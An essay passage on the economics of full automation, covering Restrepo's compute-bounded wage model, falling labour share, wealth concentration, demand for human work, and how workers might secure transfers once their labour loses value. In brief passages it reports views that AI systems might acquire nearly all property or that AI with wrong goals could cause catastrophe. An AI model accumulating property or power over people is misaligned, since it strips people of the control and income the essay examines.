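In Fornaro and Wolf's boom, machines take over a few more tasks and people keep most of the rest. Full automation, when machines can do every kind of paid work, is a much harder test for wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, extends the task model he developed with Acemoglu to this case. He concludes that people would still earn wages, and on average higher ones than in an economy without AI, but that wages would shrink to almost nothing as a share of income. (He sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.)

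### A wage measured in compute

Restrepo assumes that AI can do any job if it has enough compute, and that total compute keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot grow indefinitely without either more of that work or an unlimited rise in its price. Producing food and energy, running deliveries and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. He calls other work supplementary because the economy can keep growing with the same amount of it. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and academic economics.

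As compute grows, AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work. A person who competes with it then earns what her work saves in compute:

wage = value of one unit of compute × units it would take to replace her

If AI needs 100 units of computing power to do an accountant's job, and each unit could earn $0.30 an hour elsewhere, a firm gains by hiring the accountant at any wage below $30 an hour. People in supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than the computing power needed to replace them could earn elsewhere, because firms would automate their jobs if their wages were higher.

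A small economy with 100 workers shows how wages reach that point. It has two essential kinds of work, farming and nursing, and output is twice the square root of the product of the two amounts of work. Replacing a farmer takes one unit of compute, and replacing a nurse takes four.

| Units of compute | 0 | 100 | 400 | 800 | 3,200 | 409,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 1,800 | 205,000 |
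| Wage per worker | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Labour share | 100% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |

AI starts with farming, and people move into nursing. Once they have all moved, more compute makes food more plentiful and nurses relatively scarcer, so the wage rises. At 400 units, the compute would be enough to replace all 100 workers. Beyond that point, AI does nursing too, and the wage stays at 2 while the economy keeps growing.

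In general, the labour share cannot exceed R/(R + C), where R is the compute needed to replace all workers and C is the compute that exists. This limit is 50% when R and C are equal, and falls to about 0.1% if C then doubles ten times.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On these figures the world is still far from the 50% mark, because compute would have to double 15 to 22 times to match the brains of 3.5 billion workers. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and AI may not need as much computing as a whole brain to do a person's job. If it needed a hundredth as much, the world would reach the 50% mark almost seven doublings sooner.

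### Why comparative advantage does not keep the labour share up

People in this economy have a comparative advantage in nursing at every stage, but competition among owners of compute prevents them from keeping nursing to themselves. If people did all the nursing and all 3,200 units of compute were in farming, each nurse would earn 5.66 instead of 2. But a unit of compute would then earn eight times as much in nursing as in farming, so owners would move compute into nursing. Restrepo points out that trade theory does not guarantee complete specialisation. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country often makes both goods, and its own costs determine the price.

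Banning AI from nursing would protect nurses' pay, but output would be 1,131 instead of 1,800. If the government let AI in and taxed its owners, it could pay every worker the same 5.66 and leave the owners with more than twice as much as under the ban.

In the earlier example, more compute kept lowering the tax preparer's pay because compute ran out of valuable uses. In Restrepo's model, the value of compute stops falling once it can do every kind of essential work. Doubling compute then comes close to doubling the whole economy, so another unit is worth as much as the last.

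Wages have a lower limit because workers could leave and produce without AI. If ten workers left to farm and nurse, they would earn 1 each, as before, so a competitive economy must pay a representative group of workers at least that much on average to stay. The limit does not hold for each occupation separately, and the argument assumes that the ten take nothing scarce with them except their own labour.

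Wages can even keep growing if AI also does scientific research. In that version of the model, new technology makes people and compute more productive in the same proportion. If compute grows by 30% a year and technology by 10%, the equations imply that wages grow by 10% a year, while output grows by about 40%. Workers would become steadily richer, but their share of total income would shrink to almost nothing.

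All of this depends on AI learning the last essential job. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the alternative, in which all workers move to the essential tasks that machines cannot do and are highly paid. If AI could never do nursing, the labour share in the example would stay at 50%, and with 409,600 units of compute each nurse would earn 64 instead of 2.

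### Better than no AI, but not necessarily better than today

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), commenting on Restrepo's paper in *Discussion*, think he is too confident that workers will gain. They note that his comparison starts from an economy without any such automation, whereas the actual economy is already partly automated. In the example, suppose AI learns to nurse only after compute has reached 3,200 units. The nurses' wage first climbs to 5.66, then drops to 2 when AI can do their work. That is still twice what they would earn without AI, but about 65% less than they earned just before the drop.

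Restrepo's own account of the transition includes such falls in wages. If compute is the scarce factor, firms automate each job gradually as it becomes worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, wages can jump in one occupation and collapse in another. In this second case, when AI learns the last task that a group of workers can do, their wage always falls, because AI can already do every other task they could move to.

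Thompson and colleagues also object that materials, space and energy may limit growth whatever AI can do, and that some work depends on a human doing it. For example, few people would watch a football season played by machines. Thompson and colleagues don't think the need for humans in some work threatens Restrepo's conclusions about growth, since the economy can grow without automating athletes.

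Their last objection is that compute may not keep growing so fast. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in the decade to 2003, but by 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also expect some tasks to need vastly more compute than others, and cite a reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI had scored 16%. Later models have far exceeded that score. Slow growth in compute would delay Restrepo's outcome and give people more time to change jobs, but it would not change where the economy ends up.

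### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income goes to the owners of machines, how well most people do economically depends on what they own. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% held 39%, and the bottom half held 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Many families own a home, and homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. But a house in the suburbs of Kansas City contributes nothing to building robots or running data centres, so it gives its owner a place to live but no stake in what automation produces.

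Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation might push it to around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

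They expect inequality to keep rising after that because the rich save more of their income. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests half. The first will be 6.5 times as rich as the second after 50 years and 42 times as rich after 100. In the past, saving on this scale partly offset its own effect on inequality, because more machines lowered the return on capital and raised wages. Under full automation, machines no longer need people to work with them, so more machines would not have this effect.

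Rich investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value but a large fund can investigate before investing. They expect the trend to continue, though AI might also make it easier to value such firms or to pool small savings.

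Today founders can become richer than old families, and young people can build up savings from their wages. Neither would work well if AI ran the start-ups and wages were tiny next to fortunes, so inheritance would matter more to a person's wealth than anything they did. Heirs could still squander their money, but their parents can use trusts to stop them.

This argument is strong on shares of wealth but weaker on poverty, because Trammell and Patel say that wages might be very high in absolute terms. It also assumes that people will keep owning the capital and that the law will keep protecting them. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds both assumptions implausible if AI is better than people at everything, including investing. He expects AI systems to end up with nearly all property if they can own it.

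### A larger capital share or the whole of it

Brian Albrecht, in the Economic Forces essay, accepts that AI may greatly raise capital's share of income but disputes that the share must reach 100%. That would happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital accumulated forever. He thinks the share could instead rise to perhaps 70 or 80% and stay there.

Capital accumulates only while it earns enough to satisfy savers and replace what wears out or becomes obsolete. If savers want 3% a year and an AI chip loses 30% of its value each year because better chips appear, the chip has to earn 33% a year before anyone wants to buy more. Albrecht doubts that returns would stay above such a level as more and more machines were built.

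Obsolescence is a weaker barrier than it looks, because chips lose value when new ones do the same work for less. If the cost of computing power falls by 30% a year, a fixed budget buys about 43% more of it each year. In Restrepo's model, a unit of compute also keeps its value, so as chips get cheaper, the return on buying them eventually exceeds any fixed required return, including 33%. Albrecht's other reason for doubt, that shortages of land or energy may limit capital, is harder to dismiss.

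Even if he is right, he has rebutted only the claim that labour's share of income falls to zero. Suppose it falls from 60% to 25% and stays there. Workers as a group gain if output grows to more than 2.4 times its current level, which is a reason for hope. But most income would come from capital, and the same few households would own most of that capital.

### Paying for a human being

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that people will run out of paid work. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he recalls that 81% of American workers were in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later. Most of the jobs that replaced farming, including his own as a podcaster, would have been hard to imagine in advance. He expects people to want things from others because those others are human, and thinks AI-generated art will make human art more desirable.

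Live music offers some evidence that people will still pay for human work when machines can do it. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* recounts that musicians campaigned against "canned music" in the late 1920s, yet live performances are still widespread after 130 years of recordings. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive raised its value by 44% if a person had made it but by only 21% if AI had. He expects spending to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. These fields employ nearly 50 million Americans.

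That number overstates how much work is protected from automation by people's preference for a human, because patients value much of what a nurse does for its results. They may want a person to sit with them but not care whether a person or a machine calculates the dose.

In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Philip Trammell works out how even a mild taste for human work could keep the labour share high. He supposes that machine-made goods can bring a person at most 10 units of satisfaction, with each extra good adding less than the one before, and that human-made goods can bring at most 1. If everyone has one unit of human-made goods, his formula gives labour 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person, 52% when there are five, and 99% when there are ten. As machine-made goods become plentiful, people value additional ones less and spend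 a larger share of their money on human-made goods.

But he doubts this will happen, mainly because companies keep inventing new things to buy. If the only soft drinks were Coke and one rival, and the supply of the rival became almost unlimited, drinkers would pay more and more for Coke. Instead, manufacturers introduced hundreds of drinks, and Coca-Cola's original recipe fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth. AI could invent new products faster than people ever have. Human services also take up the customer's time, so someone with an excellent machine-made film to watch might not go to a mediocre play even if the ticket were free.

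Imas replies that Trammell is asking a different question. Imas claims only that employment will move towards relational work, which will remain a substantial part of the economy. Trammell answers in the comments that people have grown hundreds of times richer since the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP. Trammell has the stronger argument about performers. The record for teachers and carers supports Imas more, but until now no machine could do their jobs.

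A preference for human work also doesn't guarantee good pay. If tens of millions of office workers became coaches and guides, the influx could drive down earnings, as it probably did among Britain's hand-loom weavers. A few stars might collect most of what audiences spend. If wealth becomes concentrated as Trammell and Patel expect, many people would depend on what a small number of owners chose to buy.

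Thompson also argues that owning no robots hardly matters if robots can satisfy every material desire. But a person with no income can't buy even a ten-cent meal, so the argument holds only if someone gives people the goods or the money to buy them.

### When wages and the labour share part company

How far AI replaces people depends on the elasticity of substitution, which reflects what machines can do and what customers will accept. The earlier formula from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* implies that more AI capital lowers the labour share if this elasticity exceeds 1, and lowers the wage if it exceeds about 3. The table shows the effect of 10% more AI capital when AI accounts for about a fifth of the combined input of AI and labour.

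| Elasticity | Labour share | Wage, if other capital stays fixed | Wage, if other capital can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +1.4% | +2.8% | +3.4% |
| 2 | −1.0% | +0.4% | +1.0% |
| 5 | −1.6% | −0.3% | +0.4% |

In the middle row, workers earn more but receive a smaller share. In the bottom row, both their earnings and their share fall at first, because AI crowds people out while the stock of buildings and ordinary equipment stays the same.

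The last column follows from the same equations if investors keep adding buildings and equipment until these earn their old return. The wage then rises at any elasticity, but by less the more closely AI substitutes for workers. If AI is a perfect substitute, the wage does not change, as in Restrepo's economy once AI can do nursing. A lasting fall in wages therefore requires another condition besides very good machines, such as a permanently higher return on capital, which Moll and colleagues expect, or an input that investors cannot produce.

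Existing estimates of the elasticity mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and one of the highest is about 1.3, but they come from economies in which machines still needed people. Under full automation, the elasticity would be far higher for most work, so the bottom row is more relevant to that case.

### Land and energy

Land is probably the most obvious input that investors cannot produce. Workers who left to live without AI would need land for farming and housing, and would have to outbid companies that wanted it for data centres and solar farms. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee about wages fails in this case. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that AI should help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

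To estimate roughly how much wages could fall, suppose landowners always receive 5% of income, about what Trammell and Patel estimate for all natural resources, and compute doubles ten times after it has matched the workforce. Output grows about 375-fold and the wage falls by 27%. If landowners receive 20% of income, the wage falls by 71%. Land rents grow as fast as output in both cases, so a very small part of them would cover the workers' loss. A family that owns land would be far better off, unlike one that rents.

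What people can afford also depends on how they spend the money they save when goods get cheaper. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) derives the rule that when automation makes a good cheaper, the rent on scarce things rises only if total spending on that good falls. Suppose a household spends $40 a week on automated goods and their price halves. If it buys 50% more, it spends $30 and can bid $10 more for housing and other things. If it buys three times as many, it spends $60 and puts less pressure on rents. The paper also stresses that the effect on a household depends on whether it owns any of the scarce goods.

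A worker's wage can therefore buy more computing power even as she becomes unable to afford her apartment. Suppose she earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,200 in rent. If the price of everything else she buys halves, she can still afford what she bought before as long as her rent is no more than $2,600. If her rent triples to $3,600, she can't, even though her pay buys twice as much of everything else.

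Neither outcome is certain. Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so there is still plenty of cheap land for solar panels. City housing is expensive largely because people want to live near jobs and other people, so some rents might fall if fewer people had to live near a job. Energy is less of a long-term problem than land, because companies can build more power plants. But connecting them to the grid takes years, and in the meantime households and data centres compete for the same electricity.

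### What to watch

Economists can estimate how easily AI replaces labour from how firms respond as AI gets cheaper. If the price of AI falls by 10% relative to wages and firms increase their use of AI relative to labour by more than 10%, labour's share of income falls. If they increase it by more than about 30%, wages are likely to fall too, at least until other investment catches up. Economists would have to measure this response across the whole economy, because a firm that replaces its clerks may create work for electricians elsewhere.

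The return on capital is harder to interpret, because it should be high early in any AI boom, while machines are scarce. A single year of enormous profits therefore cannot show whether Trammell and Patel's account or Albrecht's is right. If the return is still high after the stock of machines has grown many times over, Trammell and Patel's account becomes more likely and Albrecht's less so.

Pay should be compared with the cost of necessities as well as with average prices. Real wages can rise when measured against an index that mixes rent with software, even as people who spend most of their income on housing, food and electricity become poorer. For them, a better measure is how many hours they must work to pay for a month of each.

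## Whether people can still secure a share after their labour loses value

After full automation, most people may depend on a promised transfer or dividend. Whoever makes that promise today may have little reason to pay once the recipients can no longer strike, fund the government through their taxes or fight in its army. Many calls to act early are based on this risk.

### A promise in two periods

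Suppose an economy produces 100 today and 100 tomorrow, when automation is complete. Without redistribution, workers receive 30 in each period and owners receive 70. Today workers can still revolt. A revolt would permanently destroy 55% of output, leaving 45 per period for the workers and nothing for the owners. Owners can hand over at most 20 per period, because heavier taxes would drive business into activities that the state can't tax.

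| | Workers today | Workers tomorrow | Workers' total | Owners' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners give nothing | 30 | 30 | 60 | 140 |
| Owners pay today and break their promise tomorrow | 50 | 30 | 80 | 120 |
| Owners pay today and give workers the vote | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Workers revolt | 45 | 45 | 90 | 0 |

Workers would revolt rather than accept a payment now and a promise of future payments, because they know that owners will have no reason to keep paying once the threat of revolt has passed. Owners therefore do best to give workers the vote, so that workers can set future taxes themselves.

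This simplifies the model in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), which explains why nineteenth-century elites shared power with people who would then tax them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining why it awarded that year's economics prize to the two men and Simon Johnson, traces the persistence of many harmful institutions to the same inability to make binding promises.

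Surprisingly, the model implies that owners can avoid sharing power when the labour movement is strong. If workers can also revolt tomorrow, owners will pay them 15, just enough to match what a revolt would bring. When the chance of this is above two thirds, workers can expect enough from future payments to accept temporary ones, so owners never have to share power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state without real democracy, while weaker labour movements in Britain and France won the vote.

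Workers who expect automation to end their leverage for good should therefore ask for lasting power, such as the vote, rather than payments, and ask soon. But the model assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote. If owners might take it back tomorrow, workers in the example should accept it only if it has at least an even chance of lasting. In *Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson point to many military coups in Latin America that specifically aimed to reduce redistribution.

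### How well the model fits the history

British politicians sometimes said they were acting to avoid revolution. Introducing the reform of 1832, the prime minister, Earl Grey, said that its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots had broken out across the countryside in 1830, and the reform of 1867 followed an economic slump and riots in London's Hyde Park. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany were followed by democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Rulers there apparently learned from the unrest in neighbouring countries.

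The weak point is the claim that elites chose the vote because temporary payments would not have been enough. According to the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, later research found that states had no means of collecting redistributive taxes before they extended the vote. If so, British elites could not have used payments to prevent unrest. A modern government can send everyone money within weeks, so an elite today could more easily calm people without giving up power.

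Revolts also never happen in the simple model, because owners always offer just enough to prevent them. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) suggests that real elites misjudge how much people will put up with. Uncertainty could also make owners wait, because if they think workers may lose their leverage within a few years, each year of delay improves the owners' position.

### Why governments might stop needing their citizens

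*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because people vote, but perhaps even more because governments depend on them. Citizens pay most of the taxes. They serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and as officials and judges, who apply the law with some discretion. AI could take over all of these roles without anyone plotting against the public. A country that automated its army and administration would gain an advantage over its rivals, so they would follow.

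Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little influence. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming by the usual measures. Redistribution through the state does not guarantee protection from either, because it makes people depend on a government that no longer needs them.

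Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. Countries with valuable resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others, which economists call the "resource curse". Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations invest in people either because it is profitable or because people can threaten their hold on power. Suppose a child's schooling costs the state $150,000 and raises the taxes she will pay over her life by $250,000. Even a selfish government would fund her schooling. If machines do all the work, her schooling adds nothing to tax revenue and becomes a pure expense for the state, however much parents want human teachers.

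Some writers suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. They expect AI to weaken governments' incentives more than oil has, because oil eventually runs out and still requires some people to extract and guard it.

*Position* (2026) concludes that governments should pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. Passing the tax early would not guarantee continued payments, because a later government could keep the tax and stop paying the money out. This is the broken promise in the second row of the table.

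### What people would still have

Trammell and Patel think redistribution will get easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments today let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start businesses, and full automation would remove that reason. Voters also tend to regard income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

In the example, easier redistribution makes the vote more valuable to workers but also gives owners more reason to take it away. Suppose that after full automation workers receive only 5 without redistribution, instead of 30. If the state could still transfer only 20, workers with the vote would get 25 tomorrow and 75 in total, less than they could get by revolting today. If it could transfer 60, they would get 65 tomorrow and 115 in total, but owners would then gain 60 instead of 20 by taking the vote away.

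Growth should reduce that temptation. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, argues that rich people tolerate higher taxes as they get richer, since each extra dollar matters less to them. If output tomorrow were 1,000, a transfer of 60 would take only 6%. Boix also expects elections to push politicians to respond to displaced voters. He is more worried about poorer countries, which often have weaker democratic institutions and may lose factories if automation brings production back to rich countries.

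Tom Davidson makes a related case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If wages disappear, he argues, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax more than half of it. He sees no reason why the people who formally control governments and AI companies would lose that control, provided the AI does what they want. He thinks it about ten times more likely than this that a few people end up with extreme power, or that AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe. His argument is a good reply to the claim that everyone will lose power, but it offers little reassurance to people hoping for a share, because their main fear is that a few people will hold the power.

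Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep an income without being needed. They rarely strike or fight and most have stopped working, yet governments pay them large sums, partly because they vote. However, younger voters have their own reasons to support pensions, since they have parents and expect to retire, whereas the owner of an AI company does not expect to become a displaced clerk. People can also keep a legal power but lose the ability to use it. British officials still act in the king's name, but he decides almost nothing. His predecessors, though, lost their power through rebellions rather than slowly and peacefully. Losing property would also be harder to recover from, because a worker whose savings are stolen today can earn more, but under full automation she could not.

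In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), Tyler Cowen points out that any single person already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against her. People are safe because such unity is rare, and he expects rival AI systems and rival elites to keep checking one another. His argument works better against a conspiracy than against neglect, because governments and firms don't have to collude to stop spending on people who bring in no money.

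The outcome also depends on how fast people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted as this happens. Mass unemployment might instead frighten investors or lead voters to restrict AI while workers still have leverage.

### Power through disruption

Trammell and Patel also question whether power has to come from being useful. People may have power because production needs them, or because they can cause enough damage that others must take them seriously. Full automation would end the first kind of power but not necessarily the second. They compare the change to exercise, which people once got from physical work and now get at the gym. A society could likewise decide to keep power widely spread when work no longer spreads it.

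They leave open how to do this safely, and the difference between a strike and a weapon is a serious obstacle. A strike needs thousands of people, so it is hard to use for a cause few support, and it ends when both sides agree. One person could release an engineered virus, and nobody could call it back. A government facing such threats would also have a strong reason to watch everyone.

Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make armed revolt hopeless. But they also describe how scarce bronze weapons favoured small warrior elites, while iron later equipped much larger armies and spread power more widely. If only a few organisations can afford the best AI, its effect will be closer to that of bronze.

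### What happened in states that live on oil

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. When companies found oil there in the late 1960s, the country had been a stable democracy for decades, with capable officials and an active press. It still collects most of its revenue from ordinary taxes, and its economy still needs workers. Norway shows that good institutions can manage a windfall, but not whether they would do so in a state that no longer needs its people's work or taxes.

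Alaska comes closer in one respect, because it abolished its income tax in 1980 and relied on oil revenue. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend from the state's oil fund, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, because a 1976 constitutional amendment protects the fund's principal but does not guarantee the dividend. Walker's successor won office promising larger payments, yet legislators kept most later dividends below the amount set by the old formula. Alaskans had full political rights and still lost part of their payment, although much of the money went to public services rather than to a ruling family.

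Without such rights, the outcome depends heavily on the ruler. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. By 2010, Oman had cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea they had fallen only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle controlled the oil money.

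Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's generosity by the threat of revolt early in the sultan's reign, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model. But the rebellion in Oman's south ended in the mid-1970s, and public services kept improving for decades afterwards. Transfers can evidently outlast the threat that produced them, perhaps because a ruler fears it will return. Drago and Laine doubt this would hold if AI let rulers detect nearly every threat in advance.

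Researchers disagree about whether oil generally harms democracy. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets governments pay for repression and avoid taxing people. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries differ from others in many ways. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, some as far back as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and kept far more of the money.

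Oil may even help democracy in very unequal countries. Thad Dunning argued in 2008 that when a government can pay for public services out of oil revenue, the rich have less to fear from voters and less reason to support a coup. A study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not. The evidence is more hopeful for the United States and Europe than the word "curse" suggests. But every oil state in these studies still needed people as soldiers, officials and workers.

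### Devices meant to bind later governments

A promise lasts longer if it is difficult or expensive to break. Even a small yearly risk adds up. A promise with a 2% chance of being broken each year has only a 36% chance of lasting fifty years, while one with a 0.5% chance has a 78% chance.

| Device | Who could undo it | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional right to an income | A supermajority, or judges who read it narrowly | High for an open repeal, low if judges cooperate |
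| Individual shares | The holder, by selling; the company, by diluting them; the state, by seizing them | Low for a sale, high for a seizure that alarms other owners |
| Public fund | Usually a simple majority of legislators | Lost votes, if people notice |
| Seats in company governance | Legislators, or the company by changing its structure | Low once workers can't strike |

**Constitutional rights** can be strong when they are specific. Amending the American constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Illinois struck down cuts to public pensions because the state constitution forbids reducing them, even though the pension system was about $100 billion short. A vague right to a decent life would leave judges much more room for interpretation, and a government cannot honour any right to payment if it fails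 to collect the money.

People who own individual shares have powerful allies, because a government that seized those shares would also frighten the largest owners. The greater danger is that people will sell their shares. After Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold them for very little. When the United States gave about 80,000 Alaska Natives shares in new corporations as part of a 1971 land settlement, it banned sales for twenty years. Congress later extended the ban but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. But children born after the settlement had no automatic right to shares. A scheme meant to last for generations would have to provide for people born after it began.

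The state can also take over accounts held in people's own names, as Argentina did with its private pension accounts in 2008. Trammell and Patel still prefer spreading ownership of capital to paying people from the income it earns, because ownership also spreads power. If spreading power did not matter, they argue, the state might as well own everything and share the proceeds equally.

A public fund keeps people from selling their stake, but it puts the money within reach of politicians. The law governing Ireland's pension reserve fund barred withdrawals before 2025, but during the financial crisis the government changed the law and put about €20 billion from the fund into banks. An automatic dividend to every citizen would make such a change more visible, but Alaska's experience shows that the constitution would have to protect the payment as well as the fund.

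Worker seats on company boards are the weakest of these devices. Germany's rule on worker directors exempts companies with few employees, so a company could escape it by automating. Seats for public representatives would avoid that problem, but a vote on a board doesn't guarantee control. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, a threat that worked only because the company needed them.

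### The danger of a strong enforcer

A body that can make the richest companies pay must be able to inspect them, seize their assets and resist their lobbying. Those powers would also help it take control for itself. Drago and Laine warn against relying on a single dominant company or government, because people who seek power for the public good often end up using it for themselves, and nobody could then remove them.

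In the example, workers receive 50 tomorrow with the transfer and 30 without it. A weak device with a 60% chance of surviving gives them 42 on average. A strong body would always enforce the transfer unless it seized power, in which case workers would receive 10. If the chance of a seizure is 10%, workers can expect 46, so the strong body is better. At 20%, they can expect 42, the same as with the weak device. A seizure might also be permanent, which is a reason to accept some risk of broken promises in exchange for a smaller risk of tyranny.

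In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the researcher Rose Hadshar describes how growing inequality and people's weakening grasp of events could move power to a small group even without a coup. She favours stronger checks and balances and better public understanding, which would help against all of these dangers.

It would help to separate the powers, so that one agency collects the tax, another holds the shares, and courts independent of both can order payment. Several competing funds would be harder to capture than one. Governments could also keep people in the army, the police and the courts, where they could refuse an unlawful order. Keeping them there would cost money and might put a country at a military disadvantage, so governments would be more likely to commit to it if their rivals did too.

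The Intelligence Curse argues that institutions alone won't be stable, and that developers should build decentralised technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. This could delay the loss of labour's value while AI still works better with human help. Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to try to keep labour permanently necessary by choosing which technologies to develop. If they are right, wide access to AI would still help citizens check official claims and organise, but their income would have to come from property or legal rights.
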